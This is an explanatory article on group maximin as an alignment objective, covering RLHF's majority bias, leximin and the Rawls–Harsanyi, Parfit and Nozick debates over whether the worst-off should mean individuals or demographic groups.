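# Group maximin as an alignment objective: serving the worst-off demographic group, and how the definition of groups changes the result

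## What the rule says

Group maximin is a rule for deciding how an AI system should behave when the people it serves want different things. A developer who follows it divides people into groups, often demographic ones such as age bands or religions, estimates how well each candidate behaviour serves each group on average, and picks the behaviour under which the worst-off group does best. "Maximin" is short for maximising the minimum. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, the rule is a way to settle whose wishes count for how much when users disagree. The idea of judging an arrangement by its worst-off members is much older, and its best-known statement is the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which holds that social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

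An exact statement needs a little notation. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for how a model responds: for each prompt it assigns a probability to every possible response. The utility $u_i(\pi)$ is a number for how well the policy serves person $i$. The utility of a group $g$ is the average over its members,

$$U_g(\pi) = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i \in g} u_i(\pi),$$

where $|g|$ is the number of people in the group. Group maximin then picks

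$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ U_g(\pi).$$

To apply the formula, the developer scores each person under a candidate policy, averages the scores within each group, and takes the lowest of those averages. The developer does this for every candidate policy and keeps the one whose lowest average is highest. A gain to one member of a group can make up for a loss to another member, but no gain to a better-off group can make up for a loss to the worst-off group. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore describes the rule as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them.

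Two simpler rules that do not use groups are extreme cases of the formula above. If everybody is in one group, the formula becomes the average rule, which picks the policy with the highest average utility over the whole population. If each person is a group of their own, it becomes individual maximin, which picks the policy under which the worst-off person has the highest utility.

An example with ten chatbot users shows how the three differ. Eight users are under 60 and two are over. Under a policy called Brisk, the chatbot gives quick answers full of slang. Under a policy called Plain, it explains everything in full. One of the older users is a retired engineer who dislikes slang and dislikes long explanations even more. The other is a retired gardener who needs the explanations. Scores run from 0 to 10.

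| | Brisk | Plain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the eight users under 60 | 9 | 7 |
| The engineer | 4 | 1 |
| The gardener | 2 | 10 |
| Average, under 60 | 9 | 7 |
| Average, over 60 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Average, all ten | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Worst-off person | 2 | 1 |

The average rule picks Brisk, by 7.8 to 6.7. Group maximin picks Plain, because the lowest group average is 5.5 under Plain and 3 under Brisk. The two rules give different results because the groups differ in size. Moving from Brisk to Plain, the younger users lose two points each, sixteen in all, and the older users gain five in total, so the overall average falls. Group maximin gives no weight to group size, so it would still pick Plain if there were eight thousand younger users instead of eight.

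Individual maximin chooses Brisk here, as the average rule does, because the worst-off person has 2 under Brisk and 1 under Plain. Under Plain the gardener gains and the engineer loses, but the average for the over-60s doesn't show the engineer's loss. Group maximin therefore doesn't guarantee the best available outcome for the worst-off person, which is easy to miss in the literature. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which trains language models on the rule, motivates it with an egalitarian principle about the minimum utility of all individuals, but its objective takes the minimum over groups.

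Group maximin favours the policy under which the worst-off group does best, even if another policy is more equal. If one policy gives two groups 5 each and another gives them 9 and 6, the rule favours the second, because 6 is more than 5. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) built prediction algorithms on the same idea. They measured losses, where lower is better, and aimed to minimise the largest group loss rather than equalise losses. On some datasets, they found this strictly preferable.

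### Ties and leximin

Plain maximin compares policies only by the utility of the worst-off group, so it cannot distinguish between policies with the same minimum. Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, gives an example from search engine evaluation that also applies to groups. Suppose three groups have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 under one policy and 1, 0.8 and 0.1 under another. The first policy is better for the middle group and worse for nobody, but maximin ranks the two equal because both have a minimum of 0.1. A developer who chose between them at random might pick the second. Economists call the missing requirement the Pareto property, which says that a rule should prefer an option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

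Leximin fixes this by breaking maximin's ties with the utility of the second worst-off group, then the third, and so on. To compare two policies, we list the group utilities under each from lowest to highest and choose the policy with the higher utility at the first position where the lists differ. In the example, both lists start with 0.1, but the next entries are 0.9 and 0.8, so leximin selects the policy with 0.9.

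How often policies tie depends on what the minimum is taken over. Diaz reports that in one search-engine competition, 83% of the entries tied when judged by their worst single query, because nearly every system fails completely on at least one. Group averages are rarely exactly equal, so ties are more likely to come from a worst-off group that no available policy can help beyond a certain point. Every policy that brings the group to that point then ties, however differently those policies treat everyone else.

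*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes another repair. The method finds the highest minimum utility that any policy can reach, treats it as a floor, and chooses the policy with the highest average utility among those that meet the floor. The paper defines the method for individuals and notes that it also works for groups. It too satisfies the Pareto property, as long as everyone has some weight in the average, but it can choose a different policy from leximin. Suppose three groups of equal size get utilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 under one policy, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7 under another. Leximin chooses the second policy because the second-worst-off group gets 0.6 rather than 0.5, while the floor-and-average method chooses the first because its total is higher.

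### Where the utilities come from

For language models, the usual evidence of users' utilities is people's choices between responses, since no developer starts with a table like the one for the ten users. Developers usually train models on those choices with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe as the three-stage one that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022.

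The first is supervised fine-tuning. After its initial training, a language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. Developers train it on examples of good answers, around ten thousand in the InstructGPT recipe, until it reliably answers questions.

Then comes the reward model. People see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. Developers take a language model, alter it so that it puts out a single number in place of text, and train it to predict these choices. The number is the reward. What connects rewards to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ on prompt $x$:

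$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the two rewards affects the prediction, so adding 100 to every reward would change nothing. A difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that a person chooses the response with the higher reward, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

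The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the responses that scored well. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, too much of this produces text that scores well and serves people badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximise

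$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that change. Lambert notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF is still the main part in which people's preferences between responses shape the model.

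### Why a pooled reward model leans towards the majority

Standard RLHF pools everyone's choices and fits one reward model to them. Suppose 80% of the choices come from group A, whose members prefer a certain response nine times in ten, and 20% from group B, whose members prefer it one time in ten. The pooled probability of choosing that response is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A reward model without data on who made each choice fits best by predicting 0.74 for everyone, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means scoring group A's favourite about 1.05 higher than the alternative. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, in general, the best fit to pooled choices is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. They also show that the error for a group grows as its share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

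Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest preference into a strong one. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response, the policy that maximises the objective above gives them in the odds 74 to 26 raised to the power $1/\beta$. The odds stay at 74 to 26 when $\beta = 1$ but rise to about 66 to 1 when $\beta = 0.25$. Group B, which supplied a fifth of the choices, then gets its preferred answer less than 2% of the time.

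Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse the gentler case, in which the deployed model picks each response with the probability that the fitted rewards imply. They prove that, if utilities fit their linear model and users ask the same sorts of questions as the labellers saw, pooled RLHF affects people exactly as if the system drew a labeller at random for each query and did what that labeller chose. A minority therefore has influence in proportion to its share of the labelling pool. Whoever recruits the labellers sets each group's weight, probably unintentionally, and hired contractors may not resemble the users.

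Chakraborty and colleagues also show the lean towards the majority in experiments. In one, they trained the small language model GPT-2 on film reviews, with 80% of the preference data favouring positive sentiment and 20% favouring brevity. The resulting model wrote long, very positive text. In another, they used GPT-4 to simulate human annotators from two groups with different tastes, and varied the balance between the groups. With equal numbers, the reward model correctly predicted the eventual minority group's choices 70% of the time. At two to one this fell to 49%, and at ten to one to 42%, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy for the majority stayed between 72% and 73%. These groups were artificial, with tastes assigned by the researchers. Real demographic groups agree about many responses, so the gap between them should usually be smaller. But their preferences are still averaged,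 however large the language model is. Small losses may also add up. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a 2026 position paper, points out that a user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a poor fit on all of them at once.

Pooled RLHF does not quite follow the average rule, because pooled choices record how many people prefer a response but only weakly reflect how much they care. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a case in which 70% of users slightly prefer a response, by 1 unit of utility, and 30% strongly oppose it. If the opponents lose 10 units each, average utility falls by 2.3 and the average rule rejects the response. But the mild supporters choose it 73% of the time and the opponents almost never do, so it wins about 51% of the pooled choices and gets the higher reward. Making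 the opponents' loss a hundred times larger would not change this result, because they already reject the response nearly every time.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the pooled reward model as the utility function of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices, and who may not resemble any real user. They prove that if each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee the highest average utility. A minority with strong preferences can therefore do worse under pooled RLHF than under the average rule or group maximin.

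### What the rule needs

A developer can apply group maximin to a language model by fitting a separate reward model for each group, then maximizing the lowest expected reward among the groups instead of the pooled reward. This requires four inputs, whereas ordinary RLHF uses anonymous choices and requires much less.

Group maximin needs a list of groups. It takes the minimum only over the groups on this list, so people whose group is missing are protected only through any listed groups they also belong to. It also needs a way to assign people to groups, whether by asking them, checking account records or guessing from their choices. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) raises a difficulty with both requirements: max-min methods typically rely on stable, coherent groups, while users' preferences are fluid and group membership can be ambiguous or proprietary.

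The rule also needs a utility scale that means the same thing in every group, and Bradley-Terry rewards do not provide one on their own. If the older chatbot users' scores were recorded on a scale three times as long, their averages would be 9 under Brisk and 16.5 under Plain. The lowest group average would then be 9 under Brisk and 7 under Plain, so group maximin would switch to Brisk even though nobody's experience had changed.

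Finally, the rule needs enough data from each group to estimate that group's utility under every candidate policy. If a listed group has supplied no choices, the developer has no $U_g$ to include in the minimum and must either use another group's estimate or leave that group out.

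## Rawls's argument and the groups he had in mind

Group maximin owes much of its philosophical standing to Rawls's difference principle, but Rawls was writing about whole societies. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asks which principles should govern a society's basic structure, meaning the main institutions that fix people's rights and divide the benefits of working together. He answers that they are the principles people would agree on if they chose in a fair situation.

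To make the situation fair, he puts the choosers behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but they don't know their own class, talents or aims in life, so they cannot tailor the principles to their own advantage. Rawls calls this situation the original position. He argues that people in it would settle on two principles, in strict order of priority. The first guarantees everybody the same basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities satisfy the difference principle. The difference principle applies only once the liberties and opportunities are secure.

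### Why the choosers would play safe

Rawls's argument uses maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty: the chooser takes the option whose worst possible outcome is best. In section 26, Rawls says a situation calls for this rule when the chooser has no basis for judging how likely the outcomes are and cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option secures. The other options must also have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

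Rawls thinks the original position has all of these features. The veil of ignorance hides every likelihood, including the chance of being poor. His two principles already guarantee a satisfactory minimum, so the parties have little reason to gamble for more. A society that only maximised utility might, under some conditions, take away some people's liberties for greater benefits to others.

Most of this supports the two principles as a package. Someone who fears losing their liberty can insist on equal liberties and then let the average rule settle incomes. Rawls came to accept that the two issues need separate arguments. In his 1990 preface to the revised edition, he calls the case for the difference principle, once liberties and opportunities are secure, "less evident" than the case for the principles that come before it. In *Justice as Fairness*, a late restatement of the theory, Rawls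 (2001) rests the case on ideas such as publicity and reciprocity rather than on a strong dislike of uncertainty, which he thinks would be a very weak argument.

Section 17 of the earlier book illustrates the reciprocity argument with a society of two groups, one more fortunate than the other through birth and talent. Society can do the best it can for either group, or it can maximise a weighted average of the two. Rawls objects that giving any weight to the more fortunate group means valuing further gains to that group for their own sake, and so favours them twice, since luck has already favoured them. In his view, the more fortunate may gain only on terms that also improve the position of the less fortunate.

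### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi used a version of the same thought experiment in the 1950s, before Rawls did, and reached a different rule. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, supposes that the chooser has the same chance, one in $n$, of turning out to be any of the $n$ members of society. The chooser's expected utility is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n}\,u_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i,$$

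which is just the average utility of the members. A chooser who maximises expected utility therefore picks the average rule. Rawls sets out much the same reasoning himself in section 27, by imagining somebody who must decide which of several societies to join and who knows less and less about the place they would have in each.

As Harsanyi reports the disagreement, Rawls grants that equal chances are the natural assumption if the choosers use probabilities at all, but rejects using probabilities that no evidence supports. Harsanyi thinks the choosers can't avoid using them, and illustrates this with a bet. Suppose somebody can choose between $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and $100 if the candidate loses. Taking the first bet implies that they think the candidate has at least a 50% chance of winning, and taking the second implies at most 50%. Refusing both would mean giving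 up a free chance of $100. By the same reasoning, a person who follows maximin behind the veil acts as though they were almost certain to end up worst off, and Harsanyi sees no justification for such a pessimistic estimate.

He also thinks maximin is a bad rule in ordinary life. Suppose somebody in New York can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that they must fly to. The worst possible outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the dull job, however small the risk and however much better the other job is.

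Harsanyi's moral examples have the same structure. Two patients have pneumonia, and a doctor has enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle, as Harsanyi reads it, gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the healthier patient would gain far more. In general, under this rule a slight benefit to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to any number of others, provided they stay better off.

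Rawls had anticipated part of this. In section 26, Rawls considers the complaint that the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars might turn on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He compares it to a choice between two gambles, where $n$ can be any whole number:

| | If things go badly | If things go well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First gamble | 0 | $n$ |
| Second gamble | $1/n$ | 1 |

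Maximin always picks the second gamble, because its worst outcome, $1/n$, is more than 0. This may be reasonable when $n$ is 2, but when $n$ is a million it means giving up a chance at a million to guarantee at least a millionth.

Rawls replies that a just society never faces such choices. With equal liberties and fair opportunities in place, more people acquire valuable skills, and competition between them keeps the gap between top and bottom from growing very wide. He adds, in section 19 of the later book, that if the better-off could gain a great deal at a small cost to the worst-off, the state could surely tax some of that gain and pass it on. In a 1974 paper, which Harsanyi quotes, Rawls answered the medical example by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which applies to institutions and not to a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi objected that a country must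 also decide whether its health service should favour the patients who can benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill, and that this decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked at what number of people the principles of morality are supposed to change.

Neither side won this argument outright. Harsanyi accepted that the two theories agree in most situations and that maximin is a useful approximation for problems such as setting income tax rates. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the disagreement is really about which ideals to build into the veil, a question for political philosophy rather than decision theory. On his reading, Rawls's set-up without probabilities expresses ideals of autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality.

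Harsanyi's objection is harder for an AI developer to answer than it was for Rawls. Rawls's main reply relies on facts about economies, such as training, competition and taxation, which have no obvious counterpart in a language model. If a chatbot's style pleases eight thousand users and annoys two, the developer cannot transfer satisfaction from the eight thousand to the two. A small gain for one group may also come with large losses for others. A defender of group maximin has to show that such trade-offs are rare in practice, or accept what the rule implies when they occur.

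### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi were arguing about what a rational person would choose. Decades ago, political scientists began running laboratory experiments on what real people choose. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes one of these experiments, by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, and uses it as the baseline for a replication with AI agents. In the original experiment, 34 groups of five students chose among four principles for distributing income: raise the lowest income as far as possible, raise the average, raise the average subject to a guaranteed minimum, or raise the average subject to a cap on inequality. The students knew the chance of landing in each of five income classes (5%, 10%, 50%, 25% and 10%) but not which class they would get. They played practice rounds for money, and then each group had to agree unanimously on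 one principle.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran the experiments that bear most directly on AI, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*. They recruited 2,508 people across five online studies and kept the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four harvesting trees, with an AI assistant that could help some members. In most of the studies, participants believed the other three were people, although they were computer bots. The four fields had different numbers of trees, and participants expected a bonus that grew with their own harvest.

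Each participant then chose one of two principles for the assistant to follow. One was to collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the richest fields. The other was to help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Some participants chose behind the veil, before they knew which field they had, and the rest chose afterwards. The table gives the odds that participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, relative to the odds for those who knew their field.

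| Study | People recruited | Set-up | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the harvest | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | The same, with more people and a plan registered in advance | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Live game in which participants steered a figure | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
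| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The best estimate of the effect comes from the larger studies, 2 and 3, in which the veil somewhat more than doubled the odds. Study 2 was also a replication of study 1, and the drop from 9.3 to 2.6 suggests that the first, small study overstated the effect. In study 5, participants still saw bar charts of who would get what, but without a description in words the veil made no clear difference to their choices.

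Weidinger and colleagues also checked whether people stood by their choices. After the harvest, they gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would want in another round. In study 2, among participants who would now gain by switching, 66% of the veil group who had chosen to help the disadvantaged kept their choice, against 30% of those who had known their field. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest and would now gain by switching, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept theirs.

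The participants' reasons are less clear. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political orientation for even less. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by prompting people to think about fairness. But participants explained their choices after making them, and somebody who has just picked "help the most disadvantaged" will naturally describe the choice as fair. Risk attitudes came from a general questionnaire, so the comparison somewhat favors the fairness explanation.

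These results show that many people will give up some expected reward so that an AI assistant helps whoever is worst off. The result is more striking because the computer assigned the fields at random, which made the veil closer to Harsanyi's version, with known chances, than to Rawls's. However, participants had only two principles to choose from. Weidinger and colleagues note that Frohlich and his co-authors found support for mixed principles, which guarantee a minimum and maximise above it, and they suggest testing these for AI. More importantly for group maximin, the disadvantaged in the harvest were individual players with poor fields. Nobody chose between helping women and helping men, or had to accept a group average that concealed a badly served member. The experiments therefore support giving priority to the worst-off, but leave open whether "the worst-off" should mean people or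 demographic groups.

### Which positions count

Rawls specified which groups count, although his answer gave him trouble. In section 16 of *A Theory of Justice*, he points out that social positions can be subdivided endlessly, as farmers can be divided into dairy farmers, wheat farmers and so on. A theory that judged institutions from every such position would be unmanageable. He therefore picks out a few "relevant social positions", meant to be the starting places in life that institutions create.

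Rawls says that each person, for the most part, holds two relevant social positions. One is equal citizenship, which everybody shares and from which people judge questions about rights and liberties. The other is the person's place in the distribution of income and wealth. Narrower interests don't count separately. For instance, free trade may hurt workers in a particular industry for a time, but it is just if it is best from the standpoint of equal citizens or of the least advantaged.

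This leaves the problem of where the least advantaged group ends, which Rawls calls the "serious difficulty". He offers two cut-offs. One takes a social position, such as that of the unskilled worker, and includes everyone with roughly that income and wealth or less. The other includes everyone with less than half the median. The two could give groups of very different sizes, and he does not choose between them. He admits that any procedure is "bound to be somewhat ad hoc" and that at some point philosophical argument can't draw finer distinctions.

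Thirty years later, Rawls was more explicit about how to identify the group. In note 26 to section 17 of the later book, he writes that the least advantaged are whoever has the lowest prospects under a given arrangement, and that we can never pick them out by their sex or race. A different arrangement may put different people in that position. Rawls borrows a term from the philosopher Saul Kripke and says that "the least advantaged" is not a rigid designator, meaning a term, such as a personal name, that picks out the same individual in every possible situation. Like "the tallest person in the room", it can refer to different people when the situation changes. Rawls accepts that members of some social groups may often be among the least advantaged, but he treats this as a fact about who happens to be poor, not as part of the definition.

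Demographic group maximin instead fixes the groups in advance by features such as sex, religion or age, so the same people stay in the same group whichever policy the developer considers.

Rawls makes an important exception when a society assigns unequal basic rights on the basis of fixed characteristics, because those characteristics then mark out starting places too. In section 16 he names sex, race and culture. If men have greater basic rights than women, the inequality is justified only if it benefits women and is acceptable from their standpoint, and he thinks such inequalities seldom if ever pass that test. In section 18 of the later book, he extends the exception to unequal opportunities and says that "a special form of the difference principle" then applies to these groups.

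Rawls explains that he leaves race and sex out of the ordinary case because he is mainly doing ideal theory, which describes a society that already satisfies his principles. In such a society nobody would have lesser rights or opportunities because of race or sex, so the income classes should be enough. He concedes that *A Theory of Justice* omits the serious problems that existing discrimination raises, but denies that this is a fault so long as the theory has the resources to deal with them. The philosopher Charles Mills later made this omission central to his criticism of Rawls. AI developers, however, work in societies where discrimination exists and train models on text that those societies produced, so Rawls's exception applies to them more often than he expected it to apply in a just society.

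### The Indians and the British

The difference between naming groups and describing them by income has practical consequences, and an example by the philosophers Derek Parfit and John Broome brings them out. It appears in an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In India in 1800, there are three possible constitutions, which would give Indians and British people the following levels of wealth:

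| Constitution | Indians | British |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 |
| 3 | 115 | 140 |

The lowest figures under the three constitutions are 100, 110 and 115, so the difference principle selects constitution 3. But the worst-off group is the British under constitution 2 and the Indians under constitution 3. It is hard to tell the Indians that British wealth under constitution 3 works to their benefit, because under constitution 2 they would have 120 and the British would be poorer.

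*Derek Parfit's objections to John Rawls*, a summary of the debate, reports Parfit and Broome's conclusion that we then have to weigh the two groups' interests against each other, as a utilitarian would, so the size of each group matters. Each Indian has 5 less under constitution 3 than under constitution 2, and each British person has 30 more, so the average is lower under constitution 3 if there are more than six Indians for every British person. In 1800 there were far more than six.

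Rawls replies at length in section 19 of the later book. He mainly argues that the example misapplies the difference principle, because "Indians" and "British" name fixed groups and the principle compares income classes. It requires only that the worst-off under the chosen arrangement, whoever they are, do better than the worst-off under any other. The particular people at the bottom of the chosen arrangement might still have done better under a different one.

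He goes further, because he had often written as if the better-off owed something to a specific group below them. He also assumes that the three constitutions are points on a rough continuum, with many others close to each. Near constitution 3, making the British poorer would make the Indians poorer too, and in that sense British gains contribute to the Indians' position. If the Indians ask why they should not have constitution 2 instead, the answer is that the worst-off people under it would have only 110.

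Finally, he doubts that such a case could arise. If the Indians can lead the economy under one constitution and the British under another, both groups can evidently take a full part in it. Under some constitution in between, the two groups should then have about the same average, with rich and poor members in each.

If a developer fixes the groups by name, group maximin still picks constitution 3 with these figures, because 115 is the highest minimum, but the justification changes. The Indians are now one of the groups being compared, with the same members throughout, and they can fairly complain that they lost 5 so that the British could gain 30. One can still reply that somebody else would otherwise have been at the bottom. But Rawls's other defence, that reversals like this are unrealistic, is much weaker for language models. One style of answer can easily suit one group best and another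 style suit a second group best, with no blend of the two that serves both equally well.

Once incomes vary inside the groups, fixing them by name can change the choice as well. Suppose that two Indians and two British people live under one of two constitutions:

| | Constitution A | Constitution B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First Indian | 100 | 110 |
| Second Indian | 130 | 110 |
| First British person | 60 | 100 |
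| Second British person | 220 | 120 |
| Average, Indians | 115 | 110 |
| Average, British | 140 | 110 |
| Average, poorest two | 80 | 105 |

Group maximin over the named groups picks A, because the worst-off group averages 115 under A and 110 under B. If the least advantaged are the poorest two people, whoever they are, the difference principle picks B by 105 to 80. The poorest person under A is British, but the British average doesn't show this because the other British person has 220. Rawls's definition, unlike a list of demographic groups, automatically places that person in the least advantaged group.

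### Nozick's two questions

Robert Nozick, Rawls's colleague at Harvard and a critic of redistribution, also questioned Rawls's choice of groups. On page 190 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks why self-interested people behind the veil would protect the worst-off group rather than the worst-off individual. He also asks why, if they do think in groups, they would leave out groups such as depressives, alcoholics or paraplegics. Edward's *Summary of Robert Nozick's objections to John Rawls* sets out both questions.

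Rawls's argument makes it hard to justify comparing groups rather than individuals. A person behind the veil who fears the worst outcome fears being the worst-off person, and belonging to a group with a decent average doesn't protect them from that. If this fear were the whole argument, it would support individual maximin. Rawls has to defend using groups on practical grounds, because a public principle needs a few general positions that people can observe, and nobody can design a tax system around one citizen. That defense is reasonable for institutions but weaker for software, which can respond differently to each user, although a developer still has to measure how well off each user is.

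Rawls partly addresses the cases of paraplegics and depressives in section 16. He assumes that everybody's physical needs and mental capacities fall within a normal range, so that questions of health care do not arise. He wants to begin with people who take a full part in society, and worries that harder cases would distract us by arousing "pity and anxiety". He reasons that if the difference principle fails for ordinary citizens, it fails in general.

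This assumption is defensible as a way of ordering the problems of a theory, but a developer who borrowed it would have a harder time defending it. Blind people and people with depression use chatbots, and a model may serve them badly in ways that income does not reveal. Once the developer adds them to the list of groups, though, it needs a reason not to add others, and Rawls's income classes no longer provide one.

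### The trouble with relative cut-offs

Perhaps a developer could avoid lists of named groups by following Rawls more closely, defining the worst-off group as everybody below some cut-off and averaging within it. In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls called the difference principle a "limited aggregative principle", meaning that it adds up gains and losses among the least advantaged and gives that group as a whole priority over everybody else. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, found that most of the obvious cut-offs push the principle back towards leximin, which gives priority to the single worst-off person.

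They write a distribution as a list of what each person gets, so in (1, 2, 12) the first person gets 1, the second 2 and the third 12. Their only assumption about the difference principle is that one distribution is more just than another if everyone who is in the least advantaged group under either distribution does at least as well under the first, and at least one of them does better. People outside that group don't affect the comparison.

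Suppose the least advantaged are those with less than the average. In the distribution (1, 2, 12) the average is 5, so the first two people are least advantaged. In (1, 3, 5) the average is 3, so only the first person is. The first person gets 1 either way and the second does better under (1, 3, 5), so the difference principle must favour (1, 3, 5).

A natural way to add up benefits is to count what each person has up to the cut-off, which is the average. For (1, 2, 12) the cut-off is 5 and the total is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. For (1, 3, 5) the cut-off is 3 and the total is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. This method favours (1, 2, 12) because the richest person's 12 raises the average, and so more benefit is counted. It therefore contradicts the difference principle that it was supposed to express.

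That example rules out only one way of adding up, but the general result is stronger. A chain of three distributions shows how it works, again with the average as the cut-off. Someone might call (1, 9, 9) more just than (4, 4, 5) because the second person's gain of 5 outweighs the first person's loss of 3. The third distribution, (2, 3, 3), is the intermediate step.

- Between (2, 3, 3) and (1, 9, 9), only the first person is below average in either. That person has more under (2, 3, 3), so it is more just, even though the other two lose 6 each.
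- Between (4, 4, 5) and (2, 3, 3), everybody has more under (4, 4, 5), so it is more just.

If (1, 9, 9) were also more just than (4, 4, 5), the three judgements would run in a circle. So anyone who accepts the difference principle with this cut-off and wants to avoid circles must reject that trade, even though both of the people involved belong to the least advantaged group in (4, 4, 5). Tungodden and Vallentyne prove in general that, with a cut-off at the average, a distribution that gives the worst-off person less can never count as more just. They prove the same for cut-offs at some fraction of the average or the median, including half the median, one of Rawls's suggestions, as long as the worst-off person falls below the cut-off. If the worst-off person is above it, as in (5, 6, 7), the least advantaged group is empty.

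Tying the cut-off to the worst-off person's level solves this problem. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that this kind of rule never ranks distributions in a circle. But it can rank a distribution higher even though the worst-off person gets less. Suppose the least advantaged are those less than 5 units above the lowest level, and each person's level is counted only up to that cut-off. For (1, 5, 10) the cut-off is 6 and the total is 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. For (2, 2, 10) the cut-off is 7 and the total is 2 + 2 + 7 = 11. The rule therefore ranks (1, 5, 10) higher, although the worst-off person gets 1 instead of 2.

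They are not entirely happy with it, because it counts benefits up to 6 in one distribution and up to 7 in the other, and they are inclined to think that a comparison should use the same cut-off for both. But circles can return with a shared cut-off. If the cut-off is 2 units above the lowest level in either distribution, (1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) beats (2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4), which beats (2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3), which beats (1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3). They tried but failed to settle whether any rule with a shared cut-off can avoid this while still allowing trades against the worst-off person.

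A fixed list of demographic groups avoids this problem. Each policy gives each group one average, and ranking policies by their lowest group average cannot produce a cycle. This is a technical advantage of group maximin over the cut-offs that Rawls suggested. But it holds only because group membership no longer depends on how well off anyone is, so the people the rule protects may not be the worst off.

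### How much of this supports demographic maximin

Like Rawls's principle, group maximin aggregates across people. Rawls meant the least advantaged as a group, not the single worst-off individual, and group maximin averages within each group before comparing groups. Under both, no gain to the better-off makes up for a loss to the least advantaged.

Rawls compared people's positions by what he called primary goods, which include rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. He says in section 17 of the later book that his principles ignore how far people's preferences are fulfilled, whereas a reward model measures little else. If older users like a chatbot's answers less than younger users do, that is not in itself an inequality in anything Rawls thought justice should distribute. Age bands also fit his argument poorly because he compared people's prospects over a complete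 life, and most people now under 60 will eventually be over 60.

It is also unclear whether Rawls's principles govern a company's model. He wrote them for the basic structure of society, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, a 2024 article on Rawls and AI, notes that scholars disagree about what belongs to it. Some include only institutions with legal power to coerce, which leaves out private corporations. Others go by how profound an institution's effects are, and on that view a model that shapes who gets educated or hired might qualify. Rawls replied to Harsanyi that maximin is not meant for small-scale decisions, so it is difficult to cite him in support of applying it to the tone of a chatbot's answers.

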